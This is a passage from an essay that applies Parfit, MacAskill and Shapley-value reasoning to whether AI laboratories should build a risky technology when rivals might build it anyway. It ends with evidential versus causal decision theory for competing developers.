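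A builder who relies on Glover therefore has to show both that a rival exists and that its own side effects are small. A new company can seldom claim the second. George would fill a post that somebody was going to fill anyway, but a new company creates posts, attracts money and gives its rivals another competitor to worry about.

### Harm that nobody does alone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described two men who shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so each man can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we look only at the effects of each act, neither man did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

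Parfit applied a similar idea to effects too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on each victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. He thought each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

This idea needs a rule about who belongs to the group, or we could blame bystanders too. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Suppose X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. Y then saves another person's life in the only way possible, which also kills X's victim immediately and painlessly. X alone could have prevented the victim's death, so Y does not belong to the group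 that caused it. Parfit thought Y acted rightly.

Some builders may see themselves as Y, but the comparison holds only if a rival has already made the harm unavoidable and building saves somebody. Two developers that each cite the other as their reason for building are more like the two gunmen.

Parfit later changed his mind about why the gunmen act wrongly. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does, because we can ask what each person had reason to believe. If neither man knew about the other, each had reason to think his shot would kill, so each is as guilty as a successful murderer. If they agreed to shoot together, each made it more likely that the other would fire.

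In the remaining case, each man knows the other will shoot and has done nothing to encourage it. Parfit thought blame here depends on motives, such as whether the men were following orders. But he also thought each person should hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, and if holding back alone has no downside.

The draft gives the more useful test for a builder, which is based on what the builder had reason to believe at the start and whether its own plans made the rival more likely to build. If a developer drew its rivals into a race, the fact that they are now racing does not excuse it.

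### Careers in harmful industries

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, used replaceability to argue about how to do the most good with a career. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, taking the job saves only one extra life a week. A graduate might do more good by taking a high-paying job and donating most of the salary, because whoever took that job instead would probably donate very little.

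MacAskill extended this to some jobs that do harm. If Sophie works as an engineer at a petrochemical company, its emissions will probably be no higher than if someone else had the job, so nobody is worse off, and her donations will help people. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

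MacAskill set limits on what replaceability can excuse. He thought a career in the arms industry might be justified, but ruled out being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, because decent people would be unlikely to manage such work and the moral rules against it are stronger. He was willing to grant that Williams was right about George, but pointed out that many people have no deep commitment against the industry they might join. Friedrich Engels did have such a commitment, and worked for a capitalist firm he hated to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

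One objection is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. MacAskill's answer in the petrochemicals case is that emissions affect everyone in the world and Sophie does not add to them. But a replacement often harms different people. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt some poor families whom another trader would not have hurt. Those families are worse off because of the trader's choice, even if the total harm is the same.

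MacAskill thought this could still be acceptable if the harm was an unintended side effect and the benefits were much larger. He compared it to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, which may be right even though civilians die. It would not be right if it killed 100 civilians to save 101. A dangerous technology that arrives a year early, or in different hands, will also harm different people, so builders who accept this rule need to reduce the risk by much more than the break-even amount.

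Another objection is based on complicity, the idea that people who knowingly take part in a wrong share responsibility for it even if nobody needed their help. A reply to MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for harm, because responsibility for harm is shared. It cites a commentator, Allen, who claims to have spent more than three decades on Wall Street and thinks that even if everyone involved in packaging mortgages into securities donated all they had ever earned, it would not undo the damage.

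Allen's comparison covers a whole industry, so it doesn't show that any one replaceable banker made things worse. It does show that one banker's excuse can justify little, because each banker may be replaceable while the others stay, but the industry might not have existed if all of them had refused. Complicity also explains how someone can be to blame without changing the outcome, just as Suzy broke the bottle that Billy's rock would have broken anyway. It is less helpful to someone who is still deciding, since refusing may protect nobody.

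Replaceability is also hard to measure. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that the replacement usually leaves another job, which somebody else then takes, and so on down a chain. If a researcher turns down a job at an AI laboratory and it hires someone from a rival, the rival has to find a replacement too. The refusal slows AI research only if the chain ends in an empty post, a weaker researcher or someone who would otherwise have worked more slowly on AI elsewhere.

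80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd and MacAskill helped to found, popularized the argument and later played it down. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people who suit a job well are probably not very replaceable, and that anyone who uses replaceability to claim a low impact needs a much more detailed analysis.

### Two ways of dividing responsibility

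Suppose a capability would arrive in 2030 without laboratories A and B, in 2028 with B alone, and in 2027 with A, whether or not B also builds it. If both build it, A's absence would have delayed it by one year and B's would not have delayed it at all. Yet together they brought it forward by three years, so assigning each laboratory only the delay its own absence would have caused leaves two of those years unassigned.

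Shapley values remove this gap. A laboratory's Shapley value is how far it moves the date when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the laboratories could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Years A brings the date forward | Years B brings the date forward |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 1 |

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends using these values to divide credit because the shares always add up to the total and interchangeable participants get equal shares. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, Shapley values give each half the credit, even though neither made a difference by the simple counterfactual.

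If B will build the technology regardless of what A does, A's board should use the simple counterfactual, because stopping would delay the technology by one year. A government that could stop both laboratories should use the full three years. Shapley values are useful for dividing a bill. If early arrival causes $10 million of damage a year, A would pay $10 million under the simple method, leaving $20 million unpaid. Shapley values divide the full $30 million, with A paying $20 million and B paying $10 million.

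Shapley values are less suitable for dividing blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's GPT-2 model and make it freely available, with the first release doing all the damage. Each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the harm. But Parfit pointed out that blame is not a fixed quantity to share out, and that two murderers do not each deserve half the blame. If releasing the model was seriously wrong, all ten could be fully to blame.

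The shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Sempere finds that treating a government as ten separate agencies changes the figures for both the government and the charity it works with. Counting A's research teams separately could change B's share, even though B itself is the same.

The strongest case against using such shares to make decisions is an example from Parfit that predates this debate. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each one's equal share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But that person should obviously save the ten, because the other four will save the miners anyway.

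Each rescuer's Shapley value is also twenty lives, since the five are interchangeable at the mine. This is a counterexample to Sempere's informal argument that people who each maximize their Shapley value for a given cost will together do the most good. If all five did so, they would save 100 people instead of 110.

Simple counterfactuals can also lead people to choose a worse outcome. Sempere describes twenty people who can either join a project worth 100 in total, which needs all of them, or do separate projects worth 10 each. If each person counts the whole 100 as their own impact, they all join, and together produce 100 instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls Shapley values the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate. But people who really cooperate can compare 100 with 200 directly,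 without working out anyone's share. And if nineteen have already committed to the joint project, the twentieth should join, because that adds 100 instead of 10.

### When competitors reason alike

The same difficulty arises for A and B. Suppose both care only about reducing the risk from the technology. If A builds it, A will do safety research worth 1.5 years of delay, while B's research would be worth half a year. The table adds the value of the research to the years of delay.

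| | B builds | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | 2 | 1.5 |
| **A stays out** | 1.5 | 3 |

If each laboratory is sure that the other will build, each should build too, and they end up with 2 when they could have had 3. If they used Shapley values, both would stay out, because A's share of the harm (2 years) and B's (1 year) are larger than the benefits of their research. The result is best if both stay out, but if only one does, it is worse than if neither had.

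With these figures, each laboratory should stay out if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the other will. Parfit thought that two people who know they share an aim would solve such a problem easily, because each can predict that the other will aim for the best outcome. Laboratories are seldom that sure of each other, so an agreement that lets each check on the other would help a great deal.

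Even without an agreement, A might learn something about B from its own decision. If the two have similar staff, information and arguments, whatever convinces A will probably convince B too. Suppose A thinks B has a 60 per cent chance of staying out if A stays out, but only a 5 per cent chance if A builds. A cannot influence B in this example, and the chances differ only because the two reason alike.

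Evidential decision theorists think A should use these chances as they stand. Staying out is then worth 2.4 on average and building about 2.0, so A should stay out. Causal decision theorists object that A's choice does not change what B does, so A should use the same chance of B staying out in both calculations. If A initially thought it was 10 per cent likely to stay out, B's overall chance of staying out is also about 10 per cent. Staying out is then worth about 1.7 and building about 1.9, so A should build.

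David Lewis took the causal side. In 1979 he argued that this dispute also arises in the prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis thought that betrayal was rational even between people who think alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed in the 1980s, arguing that perfectly rational players know they will all reach the same conclusion and should therefore cooperate.

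The dispute matters more for rivals that want to win than for laboratories that share a goal. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both hold back, 1 if both build, 4 if it builds alone and 0 if only its rival builds. On the causal view, each should build however similar the two are, but on the evidential view, each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to make the same choice.

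Even on the evidential view, the answer changes only under fairly narrow conditions. If A already knows that B has started and won't stop, A's own decision gives it no further evidence about what B will do. The similarity also has to extend to the decision itself. Two companies may have entered a race for the same reasons and still respond differently to a proposal to leave it because one has more debt or a more nervous government behind it. And if a third laboratory with quite different views would build the capability by 2028 regardless, A and B would gain only one year by both staying out, which is worth less than their research.

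If rivals can see A stop, and are more likely to stop because of it, A's decision does affect them. Both sides of the dispute between Lewis and Hofstadter count that effect, so A can take it into account without settling the dispute. A developer that stops publicly and explains its reasons may therefore achieve more than one that stops quietly and hopes its rivals think the same way.
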